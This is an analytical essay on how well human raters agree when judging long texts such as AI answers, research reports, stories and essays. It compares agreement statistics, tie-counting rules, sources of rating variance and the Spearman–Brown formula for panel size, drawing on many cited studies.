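| Bias | 94.3% | 93.8% | 0.08 |
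| Reasoning | 30.0% | 25.8% | 0.06 |
| Efficiency | 26.5% | 22.8% | 0.05 |

The doctors almost always agreed on bias, but only because they gave the same answer to that question for nearly every text. Their agreement on correctness was only modestly better than chance, although one might expect medical training to produce a shared view.

The averages don't show that agreement declined between batches. Kappa for helpfulness fell from 0.27 in the first batch to 0.01 in the last. In the last batch, the two doctors agreed on efficiency for 11% of the questions, exactly the rate expected by chance. For that rate to be so low, they must have used the options very differently, because two people who use four options at the same rates will match by chance at least 25% of the time. One doctor seems to have been much more willing than the other to call a tie.

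### Research reports and professional work

Hwang and colleagues, who had experts rank machine-written research reports, also collected the agreement figures that other benchmarks of this kind had published. In their own study, two experts judged each of 600 pairs and agreed on 55.0%. The figures from the other benchmarks were all higher:

| Benchmark | Systems compared | Agreement between raters |
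|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Hwang and colleagues) | 6 | 55.0% |
| OpenScholar | 3 | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 4 | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA | 3 | 84% |
| DeepResearchGym | 7 | kappa 0.87 |

For a balanced two-way choice, a kappa of 0.87 requires raw agreement of about 94%. Agreement also depends on which systems the researchers compare, so the higher figure for DeepResearchGym does not show that its raters were much better than the others. When Hwang and colleagues recalculated their figures for only three of their six systems, one strong, one middling and one weak, agreement rose substantially. Several of the six were close in quality, which made many pairs hard to judge. The number of systems cannot fully explain the differences between studies, though, because DeepResearchGym had the most systems and the highest agreement.

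Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found the same pattern in professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. For 220 of the tasks, experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. The work included documents, spreadsheets and slides, and a comparison took over an hour on average. Agreement between experts was 70.8% and was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

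Agreement on a benchmark like this may therefore fall as models improve, even if the experts judge as carefully as before.

### How ties change the figure

The 70.8% for GDPval and the 55.0% for research reports are not comparable as they stand, because the researchers treated ties differently. Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. Patwardhan and colleagues gave such cases half credit. They scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then subtracted the distance between two experts' scores from 1. (They considered kappa and alpha less directly applicable to ordered scores like these, although alpha has versions for ordered scales.)

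The rule for counting ties can double the measured agreement. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two researchers in natural language processing ranked four machine-written research proposals on each of ten topics. They ranked the proposals separately on five qualities, such as novelty and clarity, and could rank proposals as equal. In 150 pairwise comparisons drawn from these rankings, the two researchers gave the same verdict 44% of the time. In 46% of the comparisons, one called a tie and the other picked a winner, and in 10% they picked opposite winners.

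These raters agreed 44% of the time if only identical verdicts count, 67% if it counts as half an agreement when one rater calls a tie and another picks a winner, and 90% if everything except picking opposite winners counts. Ma and colleagues call the last figure *non-contradiction*. All three figures are rough because they come from only ten topics, and the 95% interval around the 44% runs from 30% to 58%.

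Most of the gap between 44% and 90% comes from one researcher calling ties much more often than the other. That researcher called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged, while the other called one in at most 17% for any quality. On clarity, they gave the same verdict in only 20% of comparisons but never picked opposite winners.

The 44% figure for exact agreement is too harsh for someone who mainly wants to know whether raters would pick opposite winners. The 90% figure for non-contradiction is too generous, because a rater who calls every pair a tie will never contradict anyone. Suppose one rater calls a tie on half the pairs and another on 10%, and both otherwise choose winners at random. They will both name a winner on 45% of pairs and pick opposite winners on half of those, so their non-contradiction will be 77.5% by chance alone. Their exact agreement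 will be 27.5%, and their agreement with half credit 52.5%.

Half credit is the easiest of the three to compare across studies, because its chance level stays near 50% unless both raters call many ties or one side is a clear favourite. I can also apply it to the other studies, which give enough detail. For the medical answers, I treat "tie" and "neither" as the same, since both mean that neither answer won.

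| Material | Same verdict | Tie against a winner | Opposite winners | Agreement with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals (Ma and colleagues) | 44% | 46% | 10% | 67% |
| Research reports (Hwang and colleagues) | 55% | 28% | 17% | 69% |
| Professional work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | – | – | – | 71% |
| Medical answers (Hosseini and colleagues) | 53% | 41% | 6% | 74% |

The row for research reports relies on a guess that Hwang and colleagues gave full credit when one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. They write that half credit raises their agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%, but half credit for the remaining 45% of pairs could add at most 22.5 points. Full credit would explain the 82.9%.

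The four studies' results are much closer when scored the same way than their published figures suggest. Experts comparing long or technical texts reach about 70% agreement with half credit, which corresponds to a chance-corrected figure of at most 0.47. The chance-corrected figure is lower where ties were common or raters mostly preferred one side. This matters most for the medical answers, whose 74% agreement includes the nearly unanimous verdicts on bias.

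Raters also differ in how large a gap they need before they name a winner. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, participants who read two answers and picked one had scored them 42 points apart on average, compared with 28 points for participants who heard the answers read aloud. Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by publishing the three counts in the table: identical verdicts, ties against a winner, and opposite winners.

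### The usual range

The table below shows the main results on the single-rater, chance-corrected scale. The figures for pairwise choices assume the two sides were about equally popular, so they are probably somewhat too high.

| Material | Raters | Approximate coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers, by criterion | Two doctors per pair | 0.05–0.14 |
| HANNA stories, by criterion | Panels of three | 0.11–0.30 |
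| AI-written books | Ten volunteers | 0.17 |
| Retellings of very short stories | Three annotators | 0.16–0.40 |
| AI answers, scored from 1 to 100 | About nine online participants per answer | 0.24 |
| AI answers in pairs, early datasets | Various | 0.26–0.54 |
| Research proposals, research reports and professional work | Experts | 0.34–0.42 |
| Chinese AI answers in pairs | Three doctoral students | 0.57 |
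| Student essays | Two trained graders per essay | 0.60–0.76 |

Most of these figures are between about 0.15 and 0.55, which means that in a balanced two-way choice, two readers will pick the same text 58% to 78% of the time. Agreement in unpublished data may typically be lower, since about half of the papers with several raters in Mei and colleagues' review reported no agreement figure, and researchers have little incentive to report a poor one.

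Agreement above this range usually involves trained graders, texts that clearly differ in quality, or a narrow question. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how AI assistants use what they remember about a person, shows how much the question matters. Two annotators agreed in 99% of 400 situations (kappa 0.985) on whether a remembered preference applied. When the same two people selected every acceptable reply from a set of candidates, they chose identical sets in only 62% of situations. Requiring identical sets is a strict test, though. For example, two people who agree on 89% of individual replies will choose identical sets from four candidates only about 63% of the time.

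Agreement is lowest in studies that asked raters to judge abstract qualities separately, such as surprise, reasoning or efficiency, and among raters who used the options in different ways.

Readers can have a clear favourite even when alpha is at the low end of the usual range. If choices are coded as left or right and the same share of readers prefers the favourite in every pair, an alpha of 0.15 means about 69% of readers prefer the favourite, and an alpha of 0.55 means about 87% do.

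## Why do raters disagree, and what changes when they do not know the subject?

If one reader gives a ghost story 2 out of 5 and another gives it 4, the first may score every story lower than other people do, or the second may love ghost stories. Either may have been tired, and might give a different score tomorrow. We can't tell from the two scores alone which explanation is right, and the remedy could be a larger panel, a clearer question, or readers who know more about the subject, depending on the cause.

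### The four parts of a rating

We can separate these explanations by treating a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item quality + rater severity + taste + noise

- *Item quality* is how far this text would be above or below the overall average if everyone in the pool rated it. It describes the pool's shared opinion, which may be wrong.
- *Rater severity* is how far this person's scores are from other people's across all texts.
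- *Taste* is this person's stable liking or dislike for this particular text, beyond what the item's quality and the person's severity would predict.
- *Noise* is whatever would change if the same person judged the same text again.

Each part varies. Like the ICC, interval alpha is roughly item quality's share of the total variance:

α ≈ item / (item + severity + taste + noise)

Severity, taste and noise all appear only in alpha's denominator, so we can't tell from a low alpha which of them is large. To separate taste from noise, we need each person to rate the same texts twice.

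Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, ran an experiment of this kind with pictures. They asked 95 women, mostly psychology students, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and to rate them all again a week later. About half the women were told to follow their own taste. Their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variance | Paintings | Faces |
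|---|---|---|
| Item quality | 16% | 45% |
| Rater severity | 13% | 10% |
| Taste | 47% | 26% |
| Noise | 23% | 18% |

(The small remainder came from shifts between the two sessions.)

The shares for paintings imply an alpha of about 0.16, but these women were not answering at random. The same woman's ratings of the paintings a week apart had a correlation of 0.71, while two different women's ratings had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Even if all the women had been equally severe and perfectly consistent, alpha would have been only 16/(16 + 47), or 0.25, because they liked different paintings.

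The shares depend on the pictures and the people. Leder and colleagues chose pictures that varied in appeal, which increases the share for item quality. Some women may also have remembered their earlier scores, in which case some noise was counted as taste. Still, *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* reports that studies commonly attribute at least half the variance in aesthetic judgements to individual taste. We can't assume the same figure for essays or research reports, because their readers may share more definite standards.

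The other half of the women rated the pictures as they thought other people would. For the paintings, this raised the share for item quality only from 16% to 18%, while noise rose from 23% to 31%. Leder and colleagues had expected a small effect because they doubted that people share a standard for abstract art.

### What averaging removes

If we average the ratings of k people drawn at random from the pool, the variance due to severity, taste and noise falls to 1/k of its original size. Item quality remains. Asking one person k times is much less useful:

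| Part of the rating | Effect on alpha | Average over more people | Average over repeats by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item quality | Raises it | Remains | Remains |
| Rater severity | Lowers it | Shrinks | Remains |
| Taste | Lowers it | Shrinks | Remains |
| Noise | Lowers it | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Ten ratings from one reader give a good estimate of that reader's opinion, but estimating the pool's opinion requires ratings from different readers, such as one each from ten people. In Leder and colleagues' experiment, the average rating of each painting across a group of women had a reliability of 0.92, even though any two women agreed little.

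Averaging scores across a large panel keeps the result from depending on which readers were chosen, but it does not resolve their differences in taste. If half the readers love a story and half hate it, its average score will be middling, and a second large panel will give it the same score. That average may be all an editor needs, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular reader will enjoy the story.

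Severity is the easiest source of disagreement to deal with, since it doesn't affect pairwise comparisons or rankings in which every rater scores every text. Training can also reduce it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that pairs of trained people marking student essays differed in average severity by only 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the most severe and most generous raters in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* were about a third of the range apart. The trained markers still disagreed about which essays were better, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between their scores. This disagreement must have come mostly from taste and noise.

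### Taste and the task

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a collection of about 12,000 pairs of AI answers with three to five annotators per pair. It identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
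|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request has several reasonable interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | What the AI is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| | Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or garbled output | 14% | 24% |

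Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both collections. For example, two AI answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. One reader may want a list of considerations, while another wants a quick answer. Underspecified requests cause a different kind of disagreement. When a user told an AI to pretend to be a database server, one answer described what such a server does and the other imitated its command prompt. Readers had to decide which the user wanted before they could judge which was better.

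Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of disagreements involve individual preferences, not annotator error. That figure may be too high because they excluded pairs for which all the annotators reported ties or only slight preferences, where noise is probably most common. The cause of a disagreement is also hard to infer from the record. If one answer is seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible explanation, but someone who chose at random would leave the same record. When three of the researchers classified the causes independently, their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, with partial credit for overlapping lists of causes. The broad pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

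In the four-part model, taste includes both differences in what people like and differences in how they interpret the question, which we might want to separate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could give the same ratings in a second session, so a retest would lead us to classify their disagreement as taste, although a clearer question might remove it.

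Experts also differ in how they weigh the same criteria, as the two physicists did with the loudspeaker. Hwang and colleagues had experts rate research reports on relevance, coverage and citations, and rank them overall. One expert's rankings mostly followed their ratings for relevance and coverage, while another's depended much more on whether the citations supported the claims.

### How often people disagree with themselves

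Retests of long-form judgements are uncommon. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Participants compared two AI answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer drew on stored information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had first called it "slightly better".

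Suppose a reader has a favourite in each pair and picks it 80% of the time. A reader who judges the same pair twice will make the same choice in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two readers with identical tastes and this much noise will also agree only 68% of the time. Noise alone could produce much of the disagreement that studies of long texts usually find. Unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain the disagreement here, because the participants were judging answers to their own questions.

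These figures are very uncertain because they come from only ten people. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% interval is about 57% to 77% for the overall rate, 41% to 75% for slight preferences and 60% to 84% for strong ones. The difference between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. The rates are somewhat better than they look, because participants could switch to "about the same" in the second session, which counted as a change, so someone who answered at random would repeat a choice less than half the time.

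Ghafouri and colleagues also found noise in scores. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with AI models, some annotators had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such pairs. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

They distinguish two explanations for why an annotator scores the same text differently the second time. A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to say something, and it contains no information about what the person values. The scores for the greeting are an example, since there is hardly anything in it to like or dislike. A *constructed preference* is an opinion that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and it contains some information about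 what they value. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

Changes in wording can have a similar effect. In another dataset, annotators rated how harmful requests to an AI were. Ghafouri and colleagues found 281 cases in which the same annotator had rated two requests with the same meaning. The scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

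Raters who score at random average about the middle of the scale, so they pull every text's average towards the middle and every vote towards an even split. This may help explain why the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of requests.

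A researcher who can't run a retest may find signs of indecision in how raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) reports that annotators who went back and forth at least twice between two AI responses disagreed more often, while those who reread the text agreed more often. Going back and forth might mean the reader was undecided, but it might also mean the two responses were nearly equal in quality.

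### Why unfamiliarity can lower agreement

The share of the variance in ratings that comes from item quality depends on what the raters can see. If two research reports are equally fluent but one misstates its main findings, someone new to the field may find them about equally good, even though a specialist would see a large difference.

Newcomers to a subject can have a much lower alpha than specialists, even if they are just as consistent and no more varied in their tastes. Suppose specialists' ratings have an item variance of 1, and severity, taste and noise have a combined variance of 1. Their alpha is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. If newcomers perceive the differences between texts as only half as large, their item variance is 0.25, because variance depends on the square of the differences. With the same combined variance from severity, taste and noise, their alpha is 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 0.20.

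The effect resembles restriction of range, which also appears in Hwang and colleagues' data. Their experts agreed on 73% of pairs from the best and worst of the six systems, but on only 55% of pairs from the best two. However, a lack of knowledge can lower alpha even when the texts are very different.

Raters who cannot judge the substance still have to choose, so they are likely to rely on features they can judge, such as length, fluency or layout. This doesn't always lower alpha, because they may all use these features in the same way. If everyone prefers the longer report, agreement will be high whether or not that report is better, but if some prefer long reports and others short ones, agreement will be low.

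*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually clear case because its question had a right answer. Untrained readers guessed whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, then a leading language model. Readers were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and their agreement (alpha) was between 0 and 0.05. For texts from the older GPT-2, which were easier to recognise, readers were right 57.9% of the time and alpha was between 0.03 and 0.10.

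In a sample of 150 explanations from the GPT-3 task, comments on form were almost twice as common as comments on content. Readers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features. For example, some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author and others as a sign of a machine. Readers chose "definitely" about half the time for both GPT-2 and GPT-3 texts, so asking raters how sure they are may not identify the ones who are guessing.

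### Does expertise change what raters notice?

Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the reasons that experts and crowdworkers gave for their choices, using 50 explanations from each group. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was decisive for experts 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers were far more likely than experts to base their choice on whether an answer was concise or specific.

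Completeness is especially hard for a newcomer to judge, because it requires knowing what is missing. One expert compared two explanations of why people go bald on the top of the head, and chose the one that covered hormones and the environment over the one that covered only hormones. The expert also pointed out that both left out genetics, a major cause that a newcomer might not know to look for.

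Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, so the experts did not ignore presentation. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups judged different questions and answers from different AI models, and explanations were required from the experts but optional for the crowdworkers. The experts' explanations were also about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not measure agreement between crowdworkers, so their study supports the claim that newcomers notice different things, but not that they agree less.

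More expertise might even reduce agreement. Hwang and colleagues compared "near experts", who judged reports on questions in or close to their field, with "deep experts", who judged reports on their own questions about topics they knew intimately. Near experts agreed with an automated judge's overall preference on 65.0% of 60 pairs, and deep experts on 57.3% of 75 pairs. Both groups also reconsidered passages where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance. Near experts more often accepted the judge's answer, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

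Hwang and colleagues suggest that deep experts have more specific expectations. In the four-part model, deep expertise would increase both item quality, because experts see more of the real differences, and taste, because they develop firmer views about what matters. But the evidence is thin. The study had at most five experts in each group, the questions were different, and an eight-point gap could be chance in samples this small. It also measured agreement with a machine rather than agreement between people.

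Expertise made little difference to agreement in *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020). In this study, 50 art history students and 50 psychology students rated abstract artworks on 14 scales. The art history students knew far more about art but did not agree with each other noticeably more than the psychology students did. Overall, participants agreed on only three scales (warm to cold, heavy to light and happy to sad). The researchers had chosen fairly similar artworks, which would lower agreement in both groups. Still, the result suggests that knowledge increases agreement only if it includes a shared standard for answering the question.

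Even experts may lack a shared standard for some kinds of writing. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects agreement figures from earlier research. When seven experts rated the quality of arguments, alpha was at most 0.22, and even the two who agreed most reached only 0.35 to 0.39. Across 48 studies of reviewers assessing academic manuscripts, the average kappa was 0.17. Philosophical essays might be even harder for untrained readers to rate, because they may not notice a gap in an argument and have no settled expert view to learn from. I expect their agreement to be low, but this is an extrapolation, since none of the studies described here tested untrained readers on philosophical argument.

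### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much larger comparison of experts and non-experts. The experts were 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes in the United States, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Both groups compared pairs of excerpts, one by a trained writer and one by an AI, without knowing which was which. Each excerpt was up to 450 words long and written in the style of a well-known author. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair.

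The AI excerpts came in two kinds. For the "prompted" excerpts, an AI model received the same instructions and sample passages as the human writers. For the "fine-tuned" excerpts, the researchers first gave a model further training on the author's complete works. The results for writing quality were as follows:

| AI excerpts | Readers | Chose the AI text | Kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
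| Prompted | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 | 77% |
| Prompted | General readers | 57% | 0.08 | 55% |
| Fine-tuned | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 | 84% |
| Fine-tuned | General readers | 70% | 0.12 | 63% |

Raw agreement is calculated from the other two columns, assuming the researchers coded each choice as "AI" or "human", not by position. The 70% in the last row corresponds to the published odds ratio of 5.42, which is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text. The ratio is therefore the square of the ordinary odds, about 70 to 30.

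General readers had a much lower kappa for the fine-tuned excerpts, but a clearer overall preference. Kappa depends on how much the share of readers choosing the AI text varies from pair to pair. For general readers, a kappa of 0.12 means that this share had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points around the overall 70%. If the shares follow a bell curve, the AI text would be the majority choice among all general readers in about nine pairs out of ten.

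The standard deviation for trained writers was about 40 points. They tended to agree strongly on each pair but favoured the AI text in some pairs and the human text in others, so their kappa was high although their overall preference for AI text was weak. An editor choosing between two particular excerpts would learn more from a trained writer than from a general reader. A publisher who wants to know which kind of excerpt the public prefers would learn a good deal from a large panel of general readers, despite their kappa of 0.12.

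### Ignorance or diverse taste?

Chakrabarty and colleagues say general readers agreed so little about individual pairs because their tastes vary. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found similarly low kappas of 0.07 to 0.22 in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion study with 131 general readers. They describe these readers as inconsistent and conclude that researchers should recruit experts to judge writing.

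The readers' explanations give some support to both views. General readers tended to praise a text because it flowed well or was easy to follow. Trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, a character's inner life and the effect of particular images, and two of them often singled out the same phrase. One general reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The reader may not have known this, but someone who knew Wallace's work well could also dislike long sentences as a matter of taste.

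The evidence that ignorance causes disagreement is stronger where readers judged which excerpt was closer to an author's style. They could see an original passage, so personal liking should have mattered less. For prompted excerpts, trained writers chose the human text about 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. General readers were almost evenly split, with a kappa of 0.10, which suggests they could hardly see the differences that the trained writers saw. But for fine-tuned excerpts, 80% of general readers chose the AI text and their kappa rose to 0.26, so they could apparently recognise a resemblance when it was strong enough.

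A third possibility is that the general readers took less care. They earned about $15 an hour, while the trained writers earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality. The researchers excluded people who rushed or used AI to write their explanations, but this would not catch everyone who read carelessly. The trained writers may also have agreed partly because similar programmes had taught them to admire the same things. In that case, equally knowledgeable readers from different backgrounds would agree less.

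No reader in the larger study judged the same pair twice, so its data cannot separate these explanations. Three further tests could help:

| Test | If readers cannot see the differences | If readers see them but value them differently |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again a week later | They often change their choice, unless they rely on a fixed surface feature | They usually repeat their choice |
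| Add a known flaw to one text | They seldom notice it | They notice it, though some don't mind |
| Point out the flaw and ask again | Agreement rises | Agreement changes little |

The retest is the cheapest of the three tests but is not enough by itself, because someone who always picks the shorter text will repeat their choices without understanding either text. Careless readers would also do badly on the first two tests, so the researcher would need to include some easy pairs that any attentive reader should get right.

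The retests on pictures suggest that both explanations can be partly true. The women in Leder and colleagues' experiment knew little about art and agreed little about abstract paintings, but their own ratings were nearly as consistent over a week for paintings (0.71) as for faces (0.80). Most of their disagreement about paintings was therefore stable. But unfamiliarity can also add noise. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's own ratings were more consistent for familiar faces than for unfamiliar ones.

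## Does averaging many raters give a stable score?

Averaging can give a stable score even when individual raters agree very little, as it did for the abstract paintings in Leder and colleagues' experiment. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 predicts how quickly the average becomes more reliable as more raters join.

### The Spearman–Brown formula

Let r be the reliability of a single rater and R the reliability of a panel of k raters. We can derive R from the four parts of a rating:

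1. Set the total variance of individual ratings to 1. Item quality accounts for r of this, and severity, taste and noise for the remaining 1 − r.
2. Average the ratings of k people. Item quality still contributes r, but the rest shrinks to (1 − r)/k.
3. Ask a second panel of k people from the same pool. Its averages contain the same item quality but different severity, taste and noise. The correlation between the two panels' averages is therefore item quality's share of the variance, r / (r + (1 − r)/k).
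4. Multiply the top and bottom by k to get the usual form:

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

If r is 0.2, a panel of ten has a reliability of 2/(1 + 1.8), or 0.71. To find the number of raters for a chosen R, rearrange the formula and round up:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

| Single-rater reliability | Reliability of three raters | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
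| 0.1 | 0.25 | 21 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Three raters, the most common number in Mei and colleagues' review, are enough for a reliability of 0.80 only when individuals already agree well. Coefficients for long texts are mostly between 0.15 and 0.55. Reaching 0.80 takes 23 raters at the low end of that range and 4 at the high end.

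Each further gain in reliability takes more raters. Going from 0.80 to 0.90 takes 2.25 times as many, whatever r is. A second rater adds less when the first is already reliable, raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.89 but from 0.4 to 0.57. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) reports that recent studies have found the benefit of marking exam scripts twice to be quite small, and this may be part of the reason. Exam boards in England typically use one marker per essay because detailed mark schemes take so long to apply.

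If the averages follow a bell curve, two panels with a reliability of 0.80 will still order two randomly chosen texts differently about 20% of the time. The figure is 25% for a reliability of 0.70 and 14% for 0.90, and it is higher for texts of similar quality. Each panel's average correlates more strongly with the whole pool's average than with the other panel's, because the other panel has errors of its own. The correlation with the pool's average is the square root of the reliability, or 0.89 when the reliability is 0.80.

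The formula applies to averages, including the share of raters who choose one of two texts. It doesn't give the chance that the majorities of two panels will choose the same text.

### A direct test with word pairs

Wong and Paritosh tested the prediction by collecting two full sets of ratings for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs for testing whether software can recognise similar meanings. Online workers rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 10, with 13 ratings per pair in each set. Wong and Paritosh then averaged k ratings per pair in each set and calculated alpha between the two sets of averages.

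Alpha was 0.574 with one rating per pair and 0.940 with thirteen, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts from the single-rating value. In a stricter test, r was estimated from only two ratings per pair, and the predictions still closely matched the observed results up to thirteen raters.

Word pairs are much easier to rate than essays or stories. Everyone in the pool knows the words, each judgement takes seconds, and raters judge a single quality. The pairs also range from near-synonyms to words with almost nothing in common, so they differ widely in the quality being rated. The test therefore shows that the formula works when its assumptions roughly hold, but we need other evidence for long texts.

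### Two panels for the same research paper

The closest equivalent for long texts comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 the organisers sent a random 10% of submissions to two committees, neither of which knew about the other. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) compared the results for the 882 papers still under review when the first scores came out. Nearly all papers at the conference had at least three reviews by then.

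The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575, and 0.586 after the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers. If each committee had three reviewers, a correlation of 0.575 implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.31, and a reliability of 0.80 would take nine reviewers. If each had four, it would take twelve.

This level of reliability left many decisions to chance. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 23.0% of the papers, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted the same number at random. On average, each committee rejected half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less about the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for a talk or other special recognition and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. (These choices also took account of other considerations, such as how many people a paper would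 interest.)

### Grant proposals, analytical reports and stories

Other studies of long texts mostly estimate panel reliability from a single group of raters. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) asked 412 scientists to review 48 grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores for overall impact had a reliability of 0.2, and that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures imply a single-rater reliability of about 0.08, which means that reaching 0.80 would take 48 reviewers.

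In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) found much higher reliability for reports on invented intelligence problems. Fifteen people with experience of marking essays spent two hours learning a detailed scoring guide, then each scored the same 64 reports. Reliability was 0.37 for one rater, 0.61 for three and 0.90 for fifteen. Starting from the one-rater figure, the formula gives 0.63 for three raters and 0.90 for fifteen. This match is weaker evidence for the formula than the one for word pairs, because all the figures come from the same fifteen people.

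In *LitArc-Bench* (Su, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 81 adults in two classroom groups at a Beijing university read short literary excerpts in seven steps. After each step, they rated how positive and how intense their feelings were, and how much in control they felt. About eleven people read each excerpt. Su and colleagues repeatedly split the readers into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings over the seven steps. The typical correlation was 0.60 for positive feeling and 0.41 for both intensity and control. The readers were rating their emotions, not the quality of the writing, but the results show that even half a dozen readers may not give a stable account of how a story feels.

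### Raters from one pool

The formula assumes that both panels come from the same pool. A panel of general readers can have a reliability of 0.95 and still poorly predict what trained writers think. If the true average opinions of two pools correlate at 0.5, a panel from one pool can't be expected to correlate above 0.5 with a panel from the other, however large the panels are.

Textbooks usually derive the formula for *parallel* components, which here would mean that all raters measure the same thing equally well, but real readers seldom do. *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula* (Ellis and Sijtsma, 2024) shows that this condition is stricter than necessary. The proof concerns exam questions, which play the same role in a test as raters do in a panel. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool and their errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches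 1 at the rate the formula gives, even if the questions measure different abilities. In simulations, however, the formula predicted too much improvement when researchers started from a short test of several abilities. A pilot study with three readers who look for different things might likewise overestimate how much adding raters would help.

A panel of a few hand-picked members is not a random sample. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies the formula to five AI judges from different model families and treats the result as an upper bound because the judges are not interchangeable. Sometimes there are no more raters to sample. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of rating a child's aggressiveness. A researcher can train more students to do this, but calculating the reliability of ten parents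 makes no sense.

### Independent errors

Averaging removes errors only if different raters make different ones. Raters on the same panel may share an error because they talked to each other, saw each other's scores or read the texts in the same order.

Shared errors are especially misleading because they make raters agree more. Suppose item quality accounts for 30% of the variance in ratings, and another 10% comes from errors that everyone on a panel shares but a second panel would not. A researcher who looks only at the first panel will find a single-rater reliability of 0.40 and calculate that 14 raters give a panel reliability of 0.90. But the correlation between that panel's average ratings and those of a second panel of 14 will be 0.30/(0.40 + 0.60/14), or 0.68. However large the panels, the correlation could not exceed 0.30/0.40, or 0.75.

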